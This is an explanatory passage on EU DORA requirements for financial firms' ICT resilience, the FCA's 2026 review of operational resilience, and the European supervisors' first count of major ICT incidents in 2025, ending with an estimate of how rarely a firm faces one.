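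The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets specific requirements for financial firms' information and communication technology. Firms must have plans to keep critical functions running and to restore systems and data from backups, which they must keep separate from the live systems. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch from main systems to reserve ones. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must have a way to leave that supplier without interrupting the service. Some larger firms must also hire testers to imitate an attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years.

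In March 2026, the FCA reported that firms had made good progress in the year since its deadline. They had invested in standby data centres and in backups that nobody can alter, and some had tested jointly with their suppliers. But the FCA acknowledged that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. It cited the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services and other cloud companies as examples of what firms should test for. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) notes that the regulator saw good practice in how firms chose their important services and set their tolerances. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) says that smaller firms outside the rules should consider whether the same practices would suit them.

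The EU's supervisors published their first annual count of major ICT incidents in June 2026. Firms reported 3,383 in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). System failures and external events were the main causes, A-Team Insight reported. Only 10% of the incidents involved cybersecurity, and about a third affected more than one country. The supervisors said the total did not indicate structural weakness, because the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). But they described the risks as increasingly interconnected and urged firms to strengthen their cybersecurity because of recent advances in AI, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*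 (2026).

An average of 0.18 is about one major incident per firm every five and a half years. Incidents are probably less evenly spread than that, because one supplier's failure can affect many firms at once. Even at the average rate, a firm would have about a 41% chance of going five years without a major incident. During that time, its staff would practise recovering from one only in tests.
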